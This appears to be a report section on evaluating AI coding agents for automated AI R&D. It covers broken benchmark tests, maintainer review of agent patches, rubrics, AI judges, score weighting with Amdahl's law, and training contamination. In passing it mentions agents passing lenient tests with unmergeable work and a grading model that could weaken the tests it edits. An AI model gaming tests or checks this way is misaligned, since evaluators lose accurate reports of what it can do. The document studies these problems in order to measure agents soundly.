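Such faults are common in public tests. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the merged code, such as the function name in the `get_annotation` case. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that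 the description didn't mention. One merged change, for example, had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the problem described only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may include more. An audit of failures also tends to miss the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests make a problem look easy.

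OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, whose findings a researcher checked, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), and engineers working separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers more often chose tests that checked too little as the main fault, in 9.4% of all tasks compared with 4.1% for the agents.

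OpenAI also reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from tests that accept incomplete work, and others may have come from models that had seen the fixes in training.

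*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, whose author checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude, lists lenient tests among the most common faults. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. The author suspects that SWE-Bench Pro's builders collected any change that touched a test file, even when the developers had only adjusted an old test to a new function signature.

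Overly strict tests lower scores and overly lenient tests raise them, so a benchmark with both can produce a plausible average while misgrading many solutions. Evaluators at a lab should therefore rewrite the merged tests before using them. For the learning-rate ticket, the reuse patch would pass a test that resumes a run and checks its learning rate, and a second test with a manually set rate would catch the overwrite patch.

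In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe another solution for tests that can't avoid calling new functions. Their company, Cognition, which makes coding agents, built a tool in which a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the names and wording in the agent's patch. The edited tests then run normally. This would let a correct patch pass even if it names a helper function differently, but a model that is allowed to edit a test could also weaken it. Evaluators should at least forbid the model to change the expected results, such as the 0.0003 in the example.

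The paste patch would pass even perfect tests of behaviour, because its learning rates are right. It would cause trouble later, when somebody changes the calculation in one script and forgets the other four.

### Code that works but nobody would merge

METR has twice measured the gap between passing a project's tests and being ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed all the tests, and found that the projects could not have merged any of them as they stood.

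| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Outside the core functionality, the patches that passed had about as many faults as those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. So the agent probably saved some effort, but calling the tasks "solved" would overstate what it did.

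The sample has only four passing patches, judged by METR staff who were not maintainers of the projects. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR had spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions. Still, one of METR's explanations for the gap deserves attention: developers train models partly on tasks that a program can score automatically, so models may improve faster on what such programs check than on everything else.

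For its next study, METR turned to maintainers, who decide what gets merged. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They weren't told who had written each patch. They accepted each one or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready.

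The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower when graded by the maintainers than when graded by the tests. The difference matters even more for time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

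METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can revise after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, because the code was old. But the grading was lenient in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing patches in 2025.

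The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also show progress that a single pass rate would miss. Maintainers found barely more of Claude Opus 4's patches acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the newer model's rejected patches had only style and quality problems, while the older model's had failed the tests. A lab that wants to know how soon agents will be useful should record these reasons, because poor style is probably easier to fix with better instructions than a wrong solution.

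METR also had the maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, to check whether the tests had rejected good work. They found a valid patch for only one problem. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a valid solution, while METR counted valid solutions that the tests did reject. A test that requires the name `rescale_lr` doesn't lower the score of an agent whose fix is wrong anyway, but it will reject more good work as agents improve and more of their fixes are right. METR's check was also small and not random, so the true rate of wrong rejections could be several times higher.

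Blind review is the most direct way to learn whether a team would accept an agent's work. Labs are better placed to do it than METR was because they can ask engineers who work on the code today and run the current automated checks for them. The main difficulty is that a lab's engineers may recognise the merged change. Reviewers from a neighbouring team are less likely to recognise it, but they may also know less about how the code should look.

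### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a checklist of what a good solution must do, usually with a weight for each item. It can cover quality as well as behaviour, and its writer can decide in advance which faults matter. OpenAI's PaperBench uses rubrics to divide the replication of 20 research papers into 8,316 separately graded items.

FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues' benchmark, uses rubrics to judge whether a project would merge a patch. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers wrote the rubrics. Some rubric items are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a patch that fails them, and the rest are lesser signs of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of items it satisfies. Programs check whatever they can, including whether the patch stays within a permitted size and set of files, and whether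 the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as useful tests of a bug fix should. A language model judges the rest, such as readability.

A rubric for the learning-rate ticket might have two blockers: a run resumed on 48 GPUs must train at the right rate, and rates set by hand must not change. The overwrite patch would score zero. The reuse patch would pass, but would lose some points if it had no test. The paste patch would score zero if the author had made duplicated code a blocker; otherwise, it may score 70% or 80%.

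This sort of decision has a large effect on FrontierCode's results. One task asks the agent to replace every warning message in a program with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Many reviewers would ask for a correction, but few would say the agent had achieved nothing. When Lu and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Those scores measure agents against demanding reviewers who allow no second attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version in which a run also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

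To test a rubric, its writers try to get a lazy or wrong solution past it, and they write a valid solution that differs from the original to see whether the rubric rejects it. They also write four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out. Cognition reports 81% fewer misclassified solutions than other leading benchmarks, though it is describing its own product. Each task took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time. At that rate, a lab would need at least 4,800 hours for 120 work items, which is more than two years of one engineer's work. The learning-rate fix itself took six hours.

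AI can write the rubrics for far less money. In the system that Gerek and colleagues tested, an agent explores the old code and writes a list of weighted criteria without seeing the merged change. It is told only how many lines the change has, which sets the length of the list. A second model then grades each patch on each criterion. A rubric cost about 25 cents and a judgement about half a cent, and neither step involves running the code.

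The researchers applied this to 7,291 patches from SWE-bench Verified with known test results. Patches that passed the tests scored 0.84 on average, and those that failed scored 0.51. In a random pair of one passing and one failing patch for the same problem, the passing patch scores higher about 83% of the time. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one, and 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. Some of these disagreements come from errors in the tests.

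A new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, so evaluators should compare only patches graded with the same rubric. Gerek and colleagues claim only that the scores rank patches roughly correctly, not that a score of 0.8 means a patch is good enough. A lab could use such rubrics to compare two agents or to choose which patches deserve an engineer's attention, but not to estimate what share of its work an agent can do.

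### AI judges

An AI judge can also compare a patch directly with the merged change, as GPT-5.5 does in the system that Shahidi and colleagues built at Meta. This needs no tests or working environment. A good judge would recognize that the reuse patch does the same job as `rescale_lr`. But a judge might treat the merged change as the only right answer and mark the reuse patch down for missing a helper, or approve the overwrite patch because it looks so much like the merged change.

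Such judges can be unreliable. Gerek and colleagues cite experiments in which the strongest model tested, when judging short functions, often disagreed with the tests. It also changed correct verdicts when the code was rewritten without altering what it did. When the researchers gave their own judge more time to reason, its average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of 400 patches, with no sign of which setting was more accurate. A lab that upgrades its judge between releases can therefore see scores change even when the agent's work is no better.

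Judging whether a patch is ready to merge seems even harder. *MathlibPR* (May 2026) used the records of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, to test whether language models could tell which proposed changes were ready to merge. None of the models or agents in the study did this reliably, even when given more of the review's context or access to the whole library. Newer models may do better. The computer already checks that Mathlib's proofs are correct, so reviewers mostly judge taste, structure and usefulness to other people, which are also the grounds for rejecting the paste patch.

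### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

If evaluators know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate how many solutions are really good enough. Let *m* be the share of solutions that the team would merge, *a* the share of those that pass the tests, and *b* the share of unmergeable solutions that pass anyway. The observed pass rate *p* is then

*p* = *a* × *m* + *b* × (1 − *m*)

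and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the tests accept 95% of mergeable solutions and 40% of unmergeable ones, and half of all solutions pass. Then the mergeable share is *m* = (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 18%. Out of 1,000 solutions, about 182 are mergeable, and 173 of these pass. About 327 of the 818 unmergeable solutions also pass, so only about a third of the passing solutions are mergeable.

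The 40% rate is invented, but METR's study suggests that it is realistic. METR reports that the pass rate on the tests exceeded the maintainers' approval rate by an average of 34.9 points before its adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that the maintainers' adjusted approval rate was about 33%. About 67% of solutions were therefore unmergeable, and about 24% of all solutions were unmergeable but passed the tests. The tests thus accepted about 36% of the unmergeable solutions (24 out of 67). This calculation follows METR in treating every solution that failed the tests as unmergeable.

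The corrected figure depends heavily on *b*. The table keeps *a* at 95% and the observed pass rate at 50%.

| Unmergeable solutions that pass | Solutions that are really mergeable |
|---|---|
| 30% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 45% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 120 items, a pass rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Dividing by 0.55 widens this to about 16 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 34%, even if both error rates were known exactly. This kind of grader also understates progress. If an agent's share of mergeable solutions rose by 20 points, its pass rate would rise by only 11.

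Evaluators also can't measure *b* once and apply it to every later model. Among the failed patches that Gerek and colleagues studied, the share that passed at least some of the tests for the fix rose from 3.8% for the weakest of 15 systems to 29.8% for the strongest. Better agents make mistakes that look more like correct solutions, so a lenient test will probably accept more of them.

A safer approach is to have engineers review random samples of each model's solutions, drawn separately from those that passed the tests and those that failed. Suppose they accept 21 of 60 sampled from the 500 passes (35%) and one of 60 sampled from the 500 failures (about 2%). The estimate for all 1,000 solutions is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 2%, again about 18%, with a margin of about 6 points. This method doesn't rely on error rates measured on another model, and the 120 reviews take 40 hours at 20 minutes each.

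METR divides the raw acceptance rate by 68% to correct for reviewers' mistakes. This assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches were good, instead of the 50% that METR's method gives.

### How good is the merged change?

Every method so far treats the merged change as correct, or at least as an example of a good solution, which is often too generous. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had merged. But they rated around 85% of all these changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so about half or more of the rejected ones must have come close. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about details, and some standards may have changed since the original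 merge. Merged changes also averaged only 0.81 on the rubrics that Gerek and colleagues generated, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. Some of that shortfall is due to the rubrics, which may include requirements that weren't part of the task.

Sometimes the merged change is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one from the open-source project flipt that added an operator meaning "is not one of". The developers mistakenly made it behave like "is one of", and the tests they merged with it expected the wrong result. They later corrected the code, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails. A lab can catch many such cases by searching its history for later changes that revert or repair the merged one. It can then grade against the repaired version. This works best for items at least a few months old, because faults take time to find.

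The decision to merge also reflects things other than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, cites an analysis of 659,501 GitHub pull requests in which the submitter's earlier contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* reports that only 35.7% of the rejected agent pull requests it examined reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% showed no visible reason for rejection. An evaluator who used rejected changes as examples of bad work would therefore mislabel many of them.

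Review may also be getting less thorough as AI writes more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. The data cover public GitHub projects from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers, but not the labs' internal code. In both periods, another person reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes that showed signs of AI use.

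Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.8 times as much. If reviewers had written as many comments in total as before, each line would have received about 35% as many, a drop close to the one observed. Reviewers may be working as hard as before on far more code. Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved, but comments also fell on changes without detected AI, which makes that explanation less plausible.

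There is anecdotal evidence of the same trend inside the labs. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing that he barely looks at raw code any more. If a lab's engineers approve changes they have hardly read, a merge is mainly evidence that the automated checks passed, and tests built from it will carry over whatever the checks missed. The lab could have an engineer review each reference solution properly before it becomes a test item. At an hour each, 120 items would take 120 hours, and the corrected solutions could be used to grade every later model.

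## How should items be weighted in one score?

After grading every item, evaluators usually report the share that the agent solved, as OpenAI did with its pull-request test. In such a score, a ten-minute fix to a settings file counts as much as a month of work on the data pipeline. Evaluators can instead weight some items more heavily, and the choice of weights can greatly change the score.

### Four possible weights

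Let *x* be 1 if the agent solves an item and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the item's weight. Then

score = (sum of *w* × *x*) / (sum of *w*)

There are four main candidates for *w*.

| Weight | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Equal (every item counts as 1) | How likely is the agent to finish an item picked at random? |
| Engineer time | What share of the engineers' hours could the agent take over? |
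| Money | What share of the cost of the work could the agent take over? |
| Effect on progress | How much of the lab's progress came from work the agent can do? |

An invented set of 100 items shows how far the first two can differ.

| Engineer time per item | Items | Solved by the agent | Hours in total | Hours of solved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70 | 63 (90%) | 70 | 63 |
| 4 hours | 25 | 15 (60%) | 100 | 60 |
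| 40 hours | 5 | 0 (0%) | 200 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 370 | 123 |

With equal weights, the score is 78%. With time weights, it is 123/370, or 33%, because the five long items account for more than half of the hours. A manager who wants to know whether the agent will finish the next ticket should look at the 78%. The 33% is closer to the share of her engineers' time that the agent could free.

Time weights will usually give the lower score, because agents do worse on longer tasks. Anthropic also found that Claude, in ordinary use, succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

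The two scores also give different weight to the same improvement. If the next model solves one of the five long items and nothing else changes, the score by count rises from 78% to 79%, while the score by hours rises from 33% to 44%. Solving all ten of the four-hour items that the old model failed would add the same amount to the score by hours.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one engineer needs 370 hours to do all 100 items one after another. If the agent does the 78 items it can solve and needs none of her time for them, she still has 247 hours of work, so she finishes about 1.5 times as fast (370/247). Someone who knew only the score by count might expect her to finish about 4.5 times as fast, since 22 of the 100 items remain.

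This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 33%. With an infinitely fast agent, *p*/*s* is zero and the speed-up is 1.5. If using the agent takes the engineer a tenth of the time she would have spent doing the work herself, the speed-up is 1.43, so a faster agent would help her very little. Checking the agent's work matters more, because if a person needs a third of the original time to finish a passing patch, as METR estimated, *s* is 3 and the speed-up falls to about 1.3.

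The formula also shows that a lab can speed up greatly without automating everything. Removing half the hours doubles the engineer's speed, and removing 90% makes her ten times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 risk report misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Teams complicate the calculation. Ten engineers could finish the 370 hours of work in 40 hours if five of them each took one of the long items, which take 40 hours each, and the other five split the rest, at 34 hours each. If the agent takes over its 78 items, the long items still take 40 hours, so the project finishes no sooner, but the engineers have 123 hours to spend on other work.

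### Do the hardest tasks come to dominate?

The forty-hour items take 54% of the engineer's time before the agent arrives and 81% of the time that remains afterwards. OpenAI concludes that, in general, the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic calls its own bottleneck in human code review a signature of Amdahl's law.

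If this is right, a score by count will be a poor guide to how fast a lab can move, and even a score by hours needs a breakdown that shows where the remaining hours are. But the calculation assumes that people will keep doing the hard tasks the old way, and they may reorganise the work. Suppose each forty-hour item consists of 30 one-hour pieces and 10 hours of decisions. An engineer hands the pieces to the agent, which solves 90% of them, and she spends an extra 5 hours describing and checking them. Each long item then takes her 18 hours instead of 40. If all five long items are done this way, 137 hours of work remain in the whole set, and the speed-up is 2.7 instead of 1.5.

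Several research teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions and worked on improving other systems instead. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks quickly.

Reorganising the work can also mean giving an agent steps that people do better. If an agent does the steps before and after, the person doing the middle step has to read the agent's output, do her part and write new instructions. Those handovers may take longer than the step itself.

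Still, splitting the long items works only if somebody knows the pieces in advance. In a bug hunt, finding out which piece matters may take most of the forty hours. Some bottlenecks also don't depend on people's time. If the 100 items include another 100 hours of waiting for experiments to finish, removing the same 123 hours of labour speeds up the work by a factor of only 470/347, or 1.35. OpenAI expects that compute may become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

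So 1.5 is a fair estimate for the lab as it works now, but it may well be too low for the same lab a year later. Evaluators could test this by having an engineer split a few long items and work through them with the agent, then comparing her hours with the original ones.

### Where the hours come from

Time weights require someone to know how long each item took. Evaluators have several ways to find out, all with problems.

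- **Logs.** The ticket tracker and the version control software record when work began and ended. But a ticket that stayed open for three days may have taken six hours of work. Time-tracking software would be more exact. Chan and colleagues propose automated tracking of how researchers divide their time, though somebody would first have to develop the software and deal with the privacy concerns.
- **Recall.** Engineers can say afterwards how long an item took. They may forget interruptions, or include the hours they spent waiting for GPUs.
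- **Staff estimates.** An expert can judge how long the work would have taken, even if nobody did it by hand. Anthropic's figure of two to three days for tracing the crashes to a debugging flag seems to be of this kind.
- **Model estimates.** OpenAI sorts its researchers' requests to agents by an estimate of how long a person would need. This is cheap enough to apply to thousands of tasks, but the model may share the staff's biases or have its own.

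The errors can be large. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers' estimates of such gains can be too high. METR also cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up means AI has automated 75% of the hours, and a twofold speed-up means 50%. An employee who answers "four" when the truth is "two" therefore overstates the automated share by 25 percentage points.

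An error that affects all items equally doesn't matter for the score. If every item in the invented set really took twice as long, the score by hours would still be 33%. An error on the long items alone matters a lot:

| True time for each "forty-hour" item | Score by hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 46% | 1.8 |
| 40 hours | 33% | 1.5 |
| 80 hours | 22% | 1.3 |

Long items are also the ones for which engineers are most likely to guess badly, since few people remember a week's work in detail.

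As agents take over the work, nobody can observe how many hours a person would need for each task. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The logs record how long those agents ran, which is no guide to how long a person would have needed.

Weighting items by the human time they take today creates a different problem, because an agent's successes count less as the agent improves. Suppose an engineer now spends five minutes on each of the 78 solved items in the invented set, to hand over the request and approve the result. Those items then have a total weight of 6.5 hours against 247 for the unsolved ones, and the score is under 3%. The weights therefore have to come from the time an engineer would need without AI, and evaluators should fix them in advance.

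Even then, unaided time can mislead. The engineer estimated that Claude's 800 fixes to Anthropic's service would have taken four years, or about 8,000 working hours. Adding the fixes to the invented set would raise its hour-weighted score from 33% to 97%. But no lab would have put an engineer on that job for four years, so the fixes freed almost none of the hours people were actually working. Anthropic's survey avoided this problem by asking about output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless. Evaluators can avoid it by giving an item no more hours than the lab would have been willing to spend on it.

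To check the estimates, a lab could keep a set of items from before 2025 with reliable logs and have a model estimate their times without seeing the logs. If it estimates 20 hours for items that took 40, the evaluators can correct its other estimates for long items. This works less well as the lab's work becomes less like what people did before 2025.

### Weighting by price

Prices avoid some of these problems, because somebody agreed to pay them. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from freelance programming jobs, is the clearest example. Every job has the price the client paid, so evaluators can add up what an agent would have earned. For each job in the coding part, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Tests that professional engineers wrote by hand then operate the finished program through a web browser. Each set of tests was independently reviewed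 three times.

In an invented set of ten jobs, eight pay $250 each and two pay $4,000 each, for a total of $10,000. An agent that completes only the eight $250 jobs earns $2,000, so it scores 80% if every job counts equally and 20% if jobs are weighted by pay.

A client who sets a price is spending her own money, which should make her more careful than an engineer filling in a survey. But the price also depends on how urgent the job is, how well each side bargains, and how many freelancers are available that week, so a dull job with a deadline may pay more than a hard job without one.

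OpenAI has not always weighted its results by price. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reported the share of coding jobs passed (pass@1). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives scores, apparently on the same basis, of 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures don't show whether the roughly one-fifth of jobs that GPT-5.3-Codex failed were the expensive ones, which a price-weighted score could have shown. OpenAI scores MLE-bench, its set of 75 machine learning competitions, in a similar way. The competitions offered $1.9 million in prizes, but the score is the share of competitions in which the agent earns at least a bronze medal.

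A lab's own tickets have no price, because the lab pays its engineers a salary whichever tickets they pick up, and nobody bids for the work. Evaluators could multiply each item's hours by the engineer's pay, but that would still be weighting by time, with senior staff's hours counting for more and all the errors in the hours carried over. They could ask what an outside contractor would charge, but a contractor would need months to learn the codebase, and the lab wouldn't give a contractor access to it.

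The labs do have one real price, the cost of running the agents. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the company's public rates, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. But this cost is a bad weight because it measures the agent's effort instead of the job's value. If an agent wasted hours on an easy ticket, that ticket would get too much weight.

### Weighting by effect on progress

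Time and money both measure what goes into the work. A lab worried about the pace of AI progress would rather know how much the work achieves, which can be far out of proportion to the time or money spent.

If the fault in the learning-rate ticket affects a run on 1,000 GPUs and nobody notices for three days, it wastes 72,000 GPU-hours, or $144,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The fix took six hours and might have been a single line. If another engineer spends a 40-hour week tidying old code, weighting items by the time they took gives the cleanup nearly seven times the weight of the fix, while weighting them by the GPU time they saved gives the cleanup no weight.

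Zero is too low for the cleanup as well. If it saves 200 engineers two minutes each working day, that adds up to over 1,400 hours a year. Nobody could have known this when the work was merged, and nobody will measure it afterwards. The value of the fix is uncertain too, because a colleague might have noticed the fault an hour later.

How much the choice of weights matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas that change the field come years apart. If so, many ordinary items each contribute a little, and weighting them by hours is a tolerable substitute for weighting them by their effect on progress. If a few decisions about what to build determine most of a lab's progress, an agent could do 90% of the hours and have little influence on the result. Anthropic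 accepts that choosing problems is still a human strength, but argues that an engineer who delegates nearly everything else can direct far more work than before.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A used a crude version of effect weights. It included only problems that had held up a major project and counted them equally. The advantage of equal counting over finer weights is that the score can't depend almost entirely on whether the agent happened to solve one item worth a thousand others.

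A rough scale may be the best a lab can do. Staff could put each item into one of three classes, say with weights of 1, 10 and 100, before anyone sees how the agent did. Otherwise they will be tempted to underrate the importance of the items it failed.

### One score or a table

A single score is convenient for a headline or a safety threshold, but very different agents can get the same one. The agent in the invented set scores 33% by hours. Another agent could solve 35 of the one-hour items, two of the four-hour items and two of the forty-hour items, and get the same score. The second agent is unreliable on small jobs but occasionally completes a week's work by itself, which should worry a safety team much more. It scores 39% by count, half the first agent's score.

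A table by task length shows the difference and lets readers apply their own weights. If another lab spends 80% of its hours on one-hour items and 20% on four-hour ones, the first agent's score for that lab is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%.

METR's time horizon is a compromise between the two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks of widely varying difficulty and defined it for any chosen success rate. Drawing a smooth line between the first agent's three success rates puts its 50% horizon at about six hours and its 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. Unlike the score by count, the horizon doesn't rise when evaluators add more easy items. But calculating the speed-up from it also requires knowing how the lab's hours divide between short and long work.

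Even a table needs a rule for partial success. At OpenAI, people still stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. An Anthropic study of AI's impact on the labour market gives full weight to work that AI does by itself and half weight to work in which it assists a person. If the first agent gave useful help on all five long items, this rule would raise its hours-weighted score from 33% to 60%. The 60% is right only if the help halves the time people need, so evaluators should measure how long people spend on such items.

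Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built its automation index from internal records such as Slack messages, and that AI leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the company's AI R&D work. Claude leads only 26%, so it must collaborate under close human direction on at least 64%. Mint doesn't say whether a two-hour task counts as much as a two-month one. If it does, Claude could be leading a much smaller share of the work measured in hours.

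Like the score by hours, the table has a weakness in that the rows that matter most have the fewest items. OpenAI's graph of success by task length omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and by that rule only the one-hour row of the invented set would appear. The agent failed all five long items, but an agent that solves 45% of such items would still fail five in a row about one time in twenty. If this agent's true rate were 45%, the score by hours would be 58% instead of 33%, and the speed-up would be 2.4. To rule out a rate above 10% with the same confidence, evaluators would need to see the agent fail 29 long items out of 29.

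## Does training on a lab's own code spoil the test?

A lab that tests its model on the lab's own past work has the questions and the answers, and it may have trained the model on them. Exposure to the answers is called *contamination*. It can happen during the test, such as when an agent finds the fix in the version history, or earlier, in training. Contamination in training is harder to deal with because evaluators can't easily remove one bug fix from a finished model the way they can delete it from a test environment.

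### Recall, familiarity and practice

Suppose a lab's model solves the learning-rate ticket. It may have trained on the merged fix and reproduced it from recall, including `rescale_lr`, almost without looking at the code. Or it may have been familiar with the codebase from training on it as it stood before the fix, and already known where the program sets the rate for new runs and that the team scales it in proportion. Any engineer who has worked at the lab for a year has the same familiarity. Or the model may have practised on hundreds of other tickets from the same repository and learned how the project's tests work.

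Evaluators can tell recall from familiarity by checking whether the information a model uses was available to anyone when the engineer started the ticket. At that point, everyone on her team could have known how new runs set their learning rate, but nobody could have known that the fix would be a function called `rescale_lr`.

If a model passes by remembering a fix from its training data, the result doesn't show ability, because next month's tickets will have no fix to remember. Familiarity with the lab's code is legitimate if the test is meant to measure what the model can do inside that lab. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, is about the effect on OpenAI's own researchers, and an assistant that knows their code helps them more.

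But familiarity with a lab's code makes comparisons across labs misleading. Suppose labs A and B each train a model on their own code, and each model solves 70% of its own lab's items and 50% of the other's. Lab A can truthfully report that its model beats B's by 20 points on real engineering work, and lab B can report the reverse. Each lab is right to use its own model, but neither model is better at engineering overall. Shahidi and colleagues compared models from Anthropic and OpenAI at Meta, and those models had presumably never trained on Meta's code. If Meta entered a model that had, that model would have an advantage that would disappear at any other company.

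The effect of practice is harder to judge. Practice may well help the model with real tickets, but practice tasks usually have to pass the same filters as test items, so the model improves most on the kind of work the test covers. In the funnel example, only 12% of the lab's changes could become test items. Suppose an agent solves 50% of such changes and 40% of the rest. After practising on thousands of old items, it solves 70% of new testable changes and 42% of the rest. Its score rises by 20 points, but its success rate on all the lab's changes rises only from about 41% to 45%. Practice therefore makes the score less representative of the lab's work, even if every success is genuine.

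### How a lab's code gets into its models

Training a model takes several stages, and the lab's own work can enter at any of them.

| Route | In the learning-rate example | What the model may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code used in pretraining, the long first stage of training | A copy of the codebase that includes the fix | Familiarity, and recall of the fix |
| Records of staff working with agents | The session in which the engineer and an agent found the cause | Recall of the diagnosis and the fix |
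| Training tasks built from past changes | The ticket as an exercise, with a reward for passing the tests | Recall if the ticket is also in the test, otherwise practice |
| Documents written after the fix | Release notes, or the new paragraph on resuming runs | Recall of part of the answer |

Deleting the pull request from the pretraining data doesn't keep the solution out, because every later copy of the codebase contains the corrected code. Staff sessions with coding agents may be the most revealing records, because they contain the request, the failed attempts and the solution in one place. These sessions also become more common as agents write more of the code, so the test items most like a lab's current work are also the most likely to have leaked through them.

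A model that has never seen a test item can still benefit if its developers have. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which presents a set of public coding tasks, notes that developers often tune the program around the model on the same tasks they later use for testing. A lab that keeps adjusting an agent's instructions until more of its 120 items pass has fitted the agent to those items without any training.

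Google Research says it used data from Google's monorepo and development processes to train the model in a system that updates old code automatically. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which relays reporting by The Information, Google is relying more on models trained on its internal code, which looks very different from public code. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* adds that Google can't release such models but can use them to improve the ones it does release.

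If so, a test of Google's public model would probably understate what AI can do inside Google. An evaluation meant to inform a threshold on automated AI R&D should use the model the staff use.

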